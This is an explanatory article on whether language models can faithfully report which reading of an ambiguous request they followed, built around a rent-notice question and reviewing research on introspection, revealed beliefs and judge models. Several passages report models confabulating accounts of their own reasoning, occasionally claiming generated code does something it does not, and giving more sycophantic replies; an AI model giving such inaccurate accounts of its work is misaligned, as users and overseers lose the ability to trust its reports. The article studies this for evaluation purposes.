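# Can language models report which reading of a vague instruction they followed?

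## What a model could be reporting when it says what it assumed

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, then adjusted to answer requests as a helpful assistant would. People often leave out of their requests something the answer depends on, such as who will read it, which country's rules apply or how much it should cover. A request like this is a *vague instruction*, and each specific way of filling in what is missing is a *reading*. Saparina and Lapata (2025) observe in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that models often commit to one reading without mentioning it, which frustrates users and creates safety risks when the reading is wrong.

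A user can ask the model what it assumed. The model's answer is its *report*. It is hard to establish whether the report matches what drove the output, because a report can be right for reasons unrelated to the model's own workings, and because sometimes the model made no definite assumption.

### A question about rent

Suppose a user asks, "How much notice must a landlord give before raising the rent?" The user doesn't specify the country, the type of tenancy or who will read the answer. The minimum notice periods below come from *Rent increases*, the UK government's guidance for England; *If your landlord increases the rent*, from mygov.scot; and *Landlord-Tenant Issues*, from the California Attorney General.

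| Place | Tenancy or increase | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| England | Private tenancy, since 1 May 2026 | 2 months |
| Scotland | Private residential tenancy | 3 months |
| Scotland | Council or registered social landlord | 4 weeks |
| Scotland | Assured tenancy, after the fixed term | One rental period |
| California | Increase of 10% or less | 30 days |
| California | Increase of more than 10% | 90 days |

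The notice period for a rent increase depends on the jurisdiction and, within Scotland, on the type of tenancy. What else the answer should include depends on whether the reader is a tenant or a landlord. Two mygov.scot pages give the same three-month rule but add different details. *Rent increases if you have a private residential tenancy* tells tenants how to refuse an increase and that their application must reach the rent officers within 21 days. *Increasing the rent for a private residential tenancy* tells landlords which form they must send and that they must allow two extra days for post or email.

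Scope is how much else the reply should include. A narrow answer for California gives only the notice period, 30 or 90 days. A broader one adds that state law limits yearly increases for most tenants to 10%, or to 5% plus the rise in the cost of living if that is lower. For those tenants, the 90-day row describes an increase the landlord may not make.

### The reading followed, the reading reported and the reading anyone could infer

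Suppose a model tells a user, "Your landlord must give you at least two months' notice, on Form 4A." Asked what it assumed, the model answers that it took the user for a private tenant in England. The reading the output followed is the way of filling the gap in the instruction that actually shaped the reply. The reported reading is the one the model names afterwards. A third reading is the one any informed person could infer from the finished text. All three agree here, but that proves very little, because a housing adviser who had never used the model could have written the same report from the reply. Form 4A belongs to English law (Stockport Council's *Dealing with rent increases* gives the same form and notice period), and "your landlord" shows that the reply is addressed to a tenant. The model can make the same inference by rereading its own words.

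A less specific reply distinguishes these possibilities. "About three months" fits both a private tenancy in Scotland and a large increase in California. If the model then reports that it assumed Scotland, the reply neither confirms nor contradicts the report. The report may still be right, but only through luck or information beyond the visible reply.

### Was there a choice to report?

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it processes the user's message and its own unfinished reply through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says this takes billions of computations per word. These computations produce a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

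The model can follow this procedure without settling on England at any particular moment. The opening words "Your landlord must give you written notice" fit England, Scotland and California. The reading may narrow only when the model produces the number, and if "two" had a probability of 55% and "three" had 30%, chance partly determined which reading the reply followed. Once the reply contains "two months", the rest will tend to fit it.

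*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A model answering the questions doesn't commit to an object at the start. Each answer only narrows the set of objects that would fit. The model produces a specific object only when asked to reveal it, and asking again from the same position sometimes yields a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

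Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and had each model confirm that it had. In separate runs, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. A model that had fixed a number in advance and answered honestly would say yes only when asked about that number. Its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should therefore add up to 1, even if it picked different numbers in different runs. For eleven of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they almost always answered no. A few models came close to 1, but one of these, a GPT-4o version from August 2024, had a sum of 2.18 when there were three numbers to choose from and 0 when there were thirty.

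These models date from 2024 and 2025. A low sum could also mean that a model had a number and denied it. The game also differs from the rent question, because a secret number doesn't affect the text until someone asks about it, while a reading usually shapes the reply. Even so, the models' confirmation that they had thought of a number was weak evidence that they had.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) know when not to act, uses the term "safety-by-luck" for cases where the model did not recognise an ambiguity and happened to follow the less risky reading. One instruction asked an agent to find an email, but the sender's name was missing, which left the sentence ungrammatical. Several emails fitted, and the agent carried on anyway. An agent that never noticed the alternatives did not choose between them, so it has no choice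 to report.

A model can make some choices before it writes the words that express them. Anthropic's researchers examined Claude's internal computations while it wrote a rhyming couplet. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model was already planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit" at the break between the lines. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that changing the target word produced an entirely different poem. A model might likewise settle on England before its first word, or it might begin to assume England only halfway through a sentence. We would need evidence about the particular reply to know which happened.

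### Four sources for a later report

The model produces its report token by token, just as it produced its reply. It can draw on the visible answer, any reasoning it wrote before answering, activations from earlier tokens, and general knowledge of how assistants behave.

The visible answer is the easiest source to use, and it is enough for the Form 4A reply. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, often where the user cannot see it. If that reasoning contains the words "the user probably rents in Scotland", the model can repeat them in its report. But standard chat interfaces discard such reasoning between turns. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) points this out and proves that the loss matters. Suppose a model sees only the public conversation, two different secrets fit that conversation, and some question has a different correct answer for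 each secret. The model's response depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot be reliably correct in both. In the paper's experiments, ordinary chat models failed to keep a consistent secret regardless of size, and keeping a private memory between turns restored consistency.

Baldelli and colleagues were thinking of games and role-play, but their argument also applies to the rent question. If the deleted reasoning mentioned Scotland and the visible reply gives only "about three months", a later report cannot show whether the reasoning mentioned Scotland or California.

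A model's activations from earlier turns remain available to it. A mechanism called *attention* lets the model use its activations at earlier tokens when it computes later ones. Between turns, the software either stores these numbers or recomputes them from the same text, with practically the same result. They can hold information that the words do not show, such as how much weight Scotland had relative to England just before the number appeared. They cannot restore information that depended on deleted reasoning, and they contain no reason for the outcome of a random draw. Only experiments can show whether models use them in reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found some ability to recall earlier internal representations and to distinguish them from text the model had read.

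A model could instead rely on general knowledge to report what it assumed. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude does sums along two parallel paths, one for a rough estimate and one for precise calculation. According to The Decoder, when Claude was asked how it had reached the result, it described a different process, apparently imitating the explanations people give. Similarly, a model might know that assistants commonly assume an American tenant and report that it did the same. Such a report would often be correct, even though it used nothing from the run in question.

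### Faithful, plausible, confabulated, introspective

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that people easily confuse. A report is *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader and *faithful* if it identifies what actually drove the output. Neither quality guarantees the other, and a faithful report can accompany a useless answer. The 30-day figure is no use to a tenant in Leeds, but "I assumed you were in California" may be an exact account of why the model gave it.

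*Confabulation* is a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that the speaker makes up afterwards instead of drawing it from the process it describes. Such an account can still be true, since the term refers only to where it came from. *Introspection* means that the report draws on the model's internal state. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li sets a demanding standard for it. The model's descriptions of itself must match its behaviour or mechanisms, and a change in one must bring a change in the other. The model must also describe itself more accurately than a second model that has the same resources and sees the same inputs and outputs. This advantage is called *privileged access*.

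A report can therefore be faithful without being introspective, as with the Form 4A reply. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues for a similar requirement, a "basing relation" that ties an explanation to the action it explains. In the paper's experiments on compiler optimisation, models often made changes that worked but gave coherent, mistaken explanations of why. Those explanations were about computer programs, not the models' own processing, so the finding applies to the rent question only by analogy.

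Researchers disagree about how much introspection to expect from models. Herrewijnen and colleagues think it is unlikely, arguing that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about that process. Lindsey's results count against the strongest form of this view, at least for concepts that an experimenter has placed in the model's activations. Lindsey also accepts that researchers cannot tell genuine introspection from confabulation through conversation alone.

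### The human case

Psychologists had already found this difficulty in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in this situation judge what would be a plausible cause rather than consult a memory of how they decided, and the knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table.

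The same theory also explains correct reports. In a companion experiment, women read a long job application in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated the applicant and then estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the application made the same estimates from a summary. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' correlated 0.98, so the readers' accuracy need not reflect self-knowledge. For liking, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the observers' was no better. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, a test that the model's report on the Form 4A reply would fail.

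Later work has qualified their pessimism about people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then stated how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The stated weights had an average correlation with the weights that best fitted the choices of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who saw all the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less well. So people sometimes know something about their choices that an observer cannot work out.

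*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection, that the stockings experiment tested whether people could report the causes of a decision, when introspection is properly about the decision process itself. This distinction is useful for models too. A user might write "flat" where an American would write "apartment", and that word might lead the model to assume England. The model could then correctly report that it assumed England and still be wrong about what led it to that assumption.

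### What researchers have tested, and in what order to test

Few studies directly test whether models can report the reading they followed. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) comes close. It uses AmbigQA, a dataset that pairs ambiguous questions with rewrites for each possible meaning. Models judge whether a question is ambiguous, and a separate evaluation records whether they ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. They recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so an agent not asking is weak evidence that it missed an ambiguity. But recognising that a question has several readings is a different ability from naming the one that shaped an answer. Most evidence on that second ability comes from related tasks, in which experimenters add a hint to the prompt, have the model decide from a table of figures, study what it infers about a user, or inject a concept into its activations.

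In many of these tasks, the experimenter knows beforehand what the model ought to report. With the rent question, the tester first has to list the possible readings and work out from the replies which one the model followed (its *revealed belief*). The tester can then ask for the report and change one thing in the instruction to see whether the reply changes as the report implies. The next steps are to search for the reading in the model's activations and then compare the model with an outside observer of the kind Nisbett and Wilson proposed. Developers can also train models to report their assumptions, or have them state a reading before they answer, but they need the earlier checks to find out whether either remedy works.

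## Finding out which reading the output followed

To check a report, a tester has to find out which reading the output followed without relying on the report. Some replies are enough to show this on their own, as the one that mentioned Form 4A was. For most others, the tester has to compare the reply with what the model writes when the instruction is unambiguous.

### One clarified version for each reading

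The comparison starts with a list of readings. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, make such lists by turning each gap in a query into a follow-up question with a set of possible answers. For "How long will it take for a child to speak with therapy?", the follow-up questions concern the diagnosis, the child's age and how often sessions take place. A question belongs on the list only if its answer would change the reply. The possible answers must be realistic, cover enough of the possibilities and each call for a different reply. Language models wrote the questions and answers. Human annotators checked those for 154 queries and judged about 76% of the questions important and about 75% of the answer sets complete. A tester who uses this method should therefore expect to miss some readings, and should keep a category for outputs that fit nothing on the list.

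The list of readings can grow quickly. Three jurisdictions, two audiences and two scopes give the rent question twelve readings. Malaviya and colleagues averaged more than nine follow-up questions per query, and nine questions with three answers each would give 19,683 combinations. Testing one gap at a time and leaving the rest of the instruction unchanged is more practical.

For jurisdiction, one clarified version is "How much notice must a landlord in England give before raising the rent?" Others replace England with Scotland or California. Another version is a request for a general answer that assumes no country, because the model may not have assumed one.

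It is better to keep the additions small, because models can miss requirements when a prompt contains many of them. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was specified alone, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% of requirements when the prompt contained 19. A clarified version that specified the country, audience, length and format all at once might produce an output that left out the detail the tester cared about.

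A model can fail to follow even a single added detail. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on questions whose answers depend on the country, first without naming the country and then naming it. Models sometimes gave the American answer even when the question named another country, and these substitutions made up a larger share of the remaining errors in the more accurate models. The tester should therefore check that the outputs of the England version describe English law before using them as a standard.

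The readings must also lead to different outputs. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues built classification tasks around this problem in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022). "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so a model that labels it correctly could be looking for either. Finding out which requires a sentence with only one of those features. Likewise, in the rent example, a reply of "about three months" could refer to Scotland or California unless it includes some further detail.

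The tester runs the vague instruction and each suitable clarified version several times under the same settings. They can then compare concrete features of the replies, such as the notice period, the form named and any limit on the increase.

For models that expose their probabilities, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, put a number on a comparison of this kind. They used ambiguous sentences that linguists had rewritten once for each meaning. For each rewritten sentence *d*, they had the model produce 100 continuations *c*. They then computed how much less probable those continuations were when the model saw the ambiguous sentence *a* instead:

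D(d) = average over c of [ log P(c | d) − log P(c | a) ]

This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A small value means that the model, given only the ambiguous sentence, is already likely to produce the kind of text it produces from the clarified sentence. As a control, Liu and colleagues replaced one noun in the ambiguous sentence with a related one, such as "library" for "school", and checked whether the divergence was larger for this distractor than for every genuine meaning. For the best model, FLAN-T5, it was larger in 81.0% of cases, compared with 32.8% expected by chance.

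A tester can classify an existing reply by computing how probable it is after each clarified instruction. If the reply is 50 times as probable after the England version as after the Scotland version, it favours England over Scotland by that factor. But Liu and colleagues warn that probability also depends on style. A model that has just read "in England" may repeat the phrase, so a reply without it could have a low probability even if it describes English law. The method also requires probabilities that some models' interfaces don't provide, which is why Liu and colleagues had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4.

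### Measuring a revealed belief

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, measures what a model assumes about its user from only the text the model writes. It then uses the results to train a decoder that reads such assumptions from activations. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may answer in euros. This shows that the model is treating the user as French, whether or not it would report this if asked. The measurement procedure has five steps.

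1. Write questions that are hard to answer without assuming something about the user. "Where can I renew my driver's license?" exposes an assumption about country, for instance if the answer names a renewal centre in Tokyo.
2. Put one of these questions to the model after the text under study, and sample several answers. Choi and colleagues took two answers per case for their large synthetic dataset and ten for real conversations.
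3. Show each answer to a second model, the judge, and ask whether the assistant was assuming a particular value of the attribute. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, chooses from a list of possible values plus "none of the above".
4. Repeat the judge's question with the options in different random orders, and record the probability that the judge gives to each option.
5. Average these probabilities over all the orders and all the sampled answers.

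If there are N answers and m orders of the options, the revealed belief in a value *a*, such as "England", is

p(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ q(a | yᵢ, lⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the i-th sampled answer, lⱼ is the judge's question with the options in the j-th order, and q is the judge's probability for the option that stands for *a*.

A high value of p(a) does not show that the model picked up anything from the user. Choi and colleagues observed that models have strong biases towards particular values and assume "USA" by default when the attribute is country. They had planted information about each user in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. To see what the model would have assumed anyway, they ran the same user question with an empty system prompt and called the result the baseline. They then kept a case only if the planted value received the highest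 probability and also passed this test:

p(a) − p_baseline(a) > 0.01

Choi and colleagues write an equivalent rule as a threshold, with the baseline on the other side of the inequality. American answers count as evidence that the model used a hint about America only if they become more frequent when the hint is present. For the smaller of their two models, Llama 3.1 8B, only 78,964 of 399,232 candidate cases passed this filter. Some of the rest were probably just poor examples, but the low number is a reason not to assume that information in a prompt shaped the output.

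A reply about rent usually contains enough detail to go straight to the judge. When it doesn't, as with "about three months", follow-up questions can help. A tester could ask whether there is a limit on the increase, and an answer that gave California's 10% cap would reveal that the model was assuming California law applied. But the model can see its earlier reply when it answers, so it may be adopting a reading that fits that reply instead of continuing with the one that produced it.

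The follow-up question can also introduce its own assumption. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. They found two questions that worked for gender in the 8B model on real conversations, but they found none without heavy bias for the other attributes or for the larger 70B model.

### Twenty runs of the rent question

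The numbers in this example are invented. A tester sends the bare rent question to a model 20 times and passes each reply to a judge, whose options are the United States, England, Scotland and none of the above. The judge picks the United States for 16 replies and none of the above for the other 4, which are general. A general reply might say that notice periods vary and that the tenant should check the lease and local law.

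If the judge is certain every time, the formula gives the United States a revealed belief of 16/20, or 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 goes to "none of the above". With only twenty runs, the margin of error is wide, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the American share is about 58% to 92%.

The United States is clearly the default reading here, but 0.80 is an average over 20 replies and doesn't show which reading any single reply followed. For the 16 American replies, the tester can compare the model's report with the country in the reply. The other 4 show no sign that the model assumed a country. If the model reported after one of those 4 that it had assumed the United States, the report would match its usual behavior but nothing visible in that reply. The tester therefore needs to keep the label for each run as well as the average.

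The bare question contains no information about the user, so 0.80 can also serve as the baseline for later tests. Suppose the user asks about bus times in Leeds before asking the same rent question, and another 20 invented runs produce 3 American replies, 15 English ones and 2 general ones.

| Reading | Bare question | After the message about Leeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.65 |
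| England | 0.00 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| None of the above | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The message about Leeds evidently changed the reading. If the user had asked about buses in Chicago instead, and 17 of 20 replies had been American, the revealed belief would be 0.85. That is only 0.05 above the baseline, a difference of one run. It would pass the 0.01 threshold that Choi and colleagues used to filter a very large dataset, but it is far too small to show whether the model used the clue in a single prompt. Nor would it show that the model ignored Chicago, since the clue and the default point to the same country. A clue that points away from the default is much more informative.

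### What models assume by default

The most thoroughly measured real default is the country a model assumes. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about laws and public services that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three system prompt conditions, and a bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by hand. The table gives the results for English prompts, first with no system prompt and then with one that demanded a single best answer.

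| System prompt | Models made in | United States | Another single country | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | United States | 29.2% | 1.2% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| None | China | 16.1% | 9.5% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| Single answer | United States | 69.6% | 22.0% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Single answer | China | 81.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

Across all seven models, demanding a single answer raised the share of responses that followed American rules to 74.5%. With Chinese prompts and the same demand, 53.3% of responses followed Chinese rules. The language effect went in the same direction in every model.

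Demanding a single answer shows which country a model picks when it has to pick one, but the demand may produce a choice that the ordinary reply didn't contain. Without that demand or a system prompt, most responses to English prompts compared countries or stayed general, so they weren't based on a single country. The single-answer figures therefore shouldn't be used to decide what the models assumed without the demand. A tester should avoid wording that forces a choice, both in the vague instruction and in the question to the judge.

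The American default appears much less often in answers to questions people actually ask. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on queries from real conversations. Their judge found an unprompted American framing in about 9% of answers without web search and 13% with it. These rates are probably lower than Wang and Suresh's partly because Wang and Suresh's prompts all depended on jurisdiction, while real users also ask about things like foods high in protein. *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalisation, looked at questions that depend on location. When models had no information about the user, they assumed an American or Western setting in most responses, without acknowledging that the location was unclear.

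The evidence on culture and audience is older and weaker. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without any context, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well each answer would suit different kinds of reader. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to best suit Western readers, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. This would suggest that a reply to the rent question is written for a layperson, who could be either a tenant or a landlord.

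Models can very strongly favour one reading when the context offers an obvious way to fill the gap in an instruction. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had models build structures from coloured blocks according to written instructions. Some instructions left out the colour or the number of blocks, and the natural assumption was that the missing detail matched the structure just built. When the speaker's omissions could always be filled this way, GPT-5.1 followed that reading in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%. The task also avoids most of the difficulties of judging which reading a model followed, because the models answer with colours and coordinates that a program can check.

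Yang and colleagues studied a wider range of gaps, including gaps in content, style and format. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and omitted the other ten, and the researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. This is a large-scale clarified-version comparison, since it shows how the same model behaves with and without a given detail.

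Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as avoiding special characters, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. When an instruction leaves them open, a model's choices about format are thus much easier to predict than its choices about what a particular situation calls for.

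These defaults were also unstable. How often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. Newer models will have different defaults, but a tester still cannot use a default measured with one prompt or model version to check a report from another.

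### Outputs that mix readings

Many outputs follow more than one reading. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that in 17.5% of responses to questions in languages other than English, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. The American answer completely replaced the local one in only 6.5%. One model, asked in Korean for "my international phone code", answered that the code depended on location and listed those for Korea, the United States and Japan. If it later reported that it had assumed Korea, the report would be wrong, even though the answer included the Korean code.

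Such lists result partly from training. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models gave more alternative answers per question after being trained to follow instructions. Wang and Suresh used separate labels for responses that named several countries without choosing one and for responses that stated only general principles. Both labels are worth copying because they keep the judge from recording a comparison or a general statement as an assumption.

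Averaging the judge's probabilities across replies can hide a mixture of readings. If the judge splits its probability evenly between England and the United States on each of 20 replies, the revealed belief is 0.50 for each country. Ten purely English replies and ten purely American ones would give the same result, even though each reply followed a definite reading. A single reply can also mix readings, for example by combining England's two-month notice period with California's limit on increases. The tester can label the notice period and the limit separately and record that the reply followed no single jurisdiction.

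### Judges that read too much into an answer

A judge model that has to name the assumption behind a text may name one that isn't there. A "none of the above" option lets it decline, but its own expectations can still influence its answer. Wang and Suresh therefore used human annotators, arguing that a judge model might share the defaults they were trying to measure. Human judgement has limits too. A second annotator, who independently labelled 150 of the responses, agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

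Judge models do well when they check for something definite. Mor-Lan and colleagues' judge, which mainly checked whether a response contained particular known answers, agreed with people on 92% of 80 sampled judgments. The model judges that Yang and colleagues used to check individual requirements agreed with people 95.6% of the time. Judge models do much worse when they have to infer whom a text would suit. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, the correlation between human and model ratings was 0.65 for age group, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for economic background. A judge is therefore more trustworthy on whether a reply follows English law than on whether it was written for a wealthy reader.

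Judges also miss assumptions. On answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, 87% of the problems that Ceron and colleagues' judge flagged were real (its precision), and it found 75% of the real ones (its recall). If those rates held for the invented 16-to-4 split, about 2 of the 16 replies labelled American would be mistakes. The judge would also have missed between 4 and 5 American replies, so all 4 it called general could in fact be American. The calculation is only illustrative, because the rates cover several kinds of problem and would differ for another set of answers, but it shows that replies under either label could be misclassified.

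The tester can use the clarified versions to check the judge directly. One test is to delete the country names from replies to the England and California versions and see whether the judge still identifies the countries. Replies to the version that asked for a general answer show how often the judge names a country without good reason. A second judge also helps. Choi and colleagues had two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, recheck the cases that GPT-4.1-mini had passed, and the stronger models sometimes caught its mistakes.

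### Readings that fit without having caused the output

An output can fit a reading by coincidence. A model that gives 21 as the legal drinking age when asked in Indonesian may be using the American rule or the Indonesian one, because the researchers' reference answers give the same age for both countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues correct for such overlaps by subtracting the share of American answers that would be expected if the model had no preference:

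American bias = observed share − expected share = 50% − 26% = 24 percentage points

This baseline removes matches that arise because countries share the same answer, whereas the one in Choi and colleagues' procedure removes what the model would have assumed without a hint. Correcting for shared answers works only across a set of questions, so it cannot show which rule the model followed when it produced a particular "21". To find that out, the tester needs a related question on which the two countries differ.

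A harder case is an output that matches only one reading on the list but came about in another way. A model might write "30 days" because that is a common notice period in many kinds of contracts, without assuming anything about where the user lives. A judge given a list with England, Scotland and California would probably choose California. The reply would also match the output of the California version, and follow-up questions might confirm the mistake, since the model would answer them with "30 days" already in the conversation.

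Choi and colleagues accept that an attribute can match a model's answers without causing them, so they also require that changing the model's internal representation of the attribute changes its answers accordingly. The comparisons described so far can show that a model replied as it would have if the user had mentioned California. To find out whether an assumption about California produced the reply, the tester has to change either the instruction or the activations.

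## Asking for the report

Once the tester has labelled the reading each reply followed, they can collect the model's reports and compare them with the labels. The result depends heavily on how the tester collects the reports. They can wait to see whether the model mentions an assumption, or ask directly. They can ask before or after the model answers, in the same conversation or a new one, and with or without a list of options. The table shows what some of these choices measure in the rent example.

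| How the tester gets the report | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reads the reply for any stated assumption | Whether the model volunteers its reading |
| Asks "Which country will you assume?" before the answer | What the model announces, which may then shape the answer |
| Asks "Which country did you assume?" after the answer | What the model concludes from a conversation that includes its own reply |
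| Asks "Which country would you assume for this question?" in a new conversation | How well the model predicts its usual reading |

### Reports that nobody asked for

Most users never ask what a model assumed, so they depend on what it reports unprompted. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), a tool for exposing hidden choices in generated code, is based on the premise that models fill gaps in a specification without telling the developer. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) compared the code that 11 models wrote with the explanations that came with it, and found that newer models report more unprompted than this premise suggests.

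In one task, the model had to write a program that predicts which children reported to a welfare hotline are at high risk of another report within six months. The request didn't say whether this meant the risk under past practice, when staff investigated some families and offered them services, or the risk if nobody investigates. Hotline staff need the second risk, because a family that did well after getting help may look safe in the records. The code shows which reading the model followed, because a program that predicts the second risk has to learn only from cases without an investigation or correct for the investigations in some other way.

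When the prompt didn't hint at which risk to predict, five models available in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote code for the second reading in only 23% of 150 responses. But 80% of the explanations mentioned that past investigations had affected the outcomes. In 86 responses, the explanation mentioned this problem but the code didn't solve it, and 63 of those responses warned the user that the code didn't estimate risk without intervention. These warnings accurately reported which reading the code followed, although the prompt had asked the models only to explain their approach.

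False reports were rare. Across this task and two similar ones on healthcare and employment, 1.1% of the newer models' responses claimed to predict the outcome without intervention when the code did something else, or claimed this while misdescribing the code. For six older models the figure was 3.8%. Models far more often omitted relevant assumptions. When the prompt told them to learn only from cases without an intervention, the method was valid only under certain statistical assumptions. The newer models named at least one of these in 21.1% of responses and the older ones in 2.4%. A user can therefore give some weight to an assumption that a current model mentions, but can infer very little when it mentions none.

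### Asking whether the question is ambiguous

Models report more ambiguity when asked about it directly, although part of the increase is spurious. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie measured the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. The table shows six of their ten models, tested without retrieved background text.

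| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called unambiguous questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When asked to answer those questions, seven of the ten gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification in more than 4.9% of cases. But most of the models also called many unambiguous questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B did so almost as often as it flagged the ambiguous ones, so its 69.7% recognition rate comes more from calling questions ambiguous in general than from telling the two kinds apart. Claude Sonnet had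 the largest difference between the two rates, about 24 percentage points. Some of the questions labelled unambiguous may in fact be ambiguous, because annotators used that label when the Wikipedia passages available to them supported only one interpretation.

The models' explanations also differed from people's. Models gave shared names as the explanation too often and scope too rarely. Scope meant the level of detail. For example, a question about where fighting took place in the First World War could be asking for continents, fronts or battles. If a model's report on the rent question mentions a country but not scope, the model may still have made a choice about scope.

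All ten models are now old. The OpenAI models run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the paper gives the Claude models' version as 3.5 in its text and 4.5 in one table. The newer models in Zhang and Coston's study volunteered far more than the older ones, so the clarification rates may also be out of date. The over-flagging still matters for test design. A tester who asks only about vague instructions can't tell whether a model would report an assumption no matter what the instruction was, so the test also needs some instructions that leave nothing open.

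### Before or after the answer

Asking a model to state its assumptions before it answers can change the answer. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, had models score what they assumed about a user, such as how much the user wanted reassurance, and then reply to the user's message. Stating the assumptions first could make the replies more sycophantic, meaning that they affirmed the user more. If a model states that it will assume a legal question is about England and then describes English law, the report matches the reply, but stating the assumption may have produced the match. Stating assumptions first can still be useful, as when research agents list theirs before starting work, but it can't show which reading the model would have followed if it hadn't been prompted to choose one.

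Asking after the answer avoids this, but the model can then read its answer before reporting. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small self-published study, found that the order made almost no difference. It gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 thirty questions that called for a numerical estimate, such as the population of Senegal, each with a sentence quoting a figure about three times too high or too low. The models also had to list anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate. They named the false figure in 100% of responses when the list came first and in 99.4% when the estimate came first.

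The wording mattered much more. When the prompt asked only for things that had changed the estimate, the rates fell to 8.9% and 5.0%. Both sets of answers are reasonable. Anyone who knows that people tend to drift towards a number they have just seen would agree that the sentence could bias an estimate, without knowing anything about the model, but whether it did depends on the particular run. With the second wording, the models named the false figure in 10 of the 24 responses whose estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, and in 15 of the other 336.

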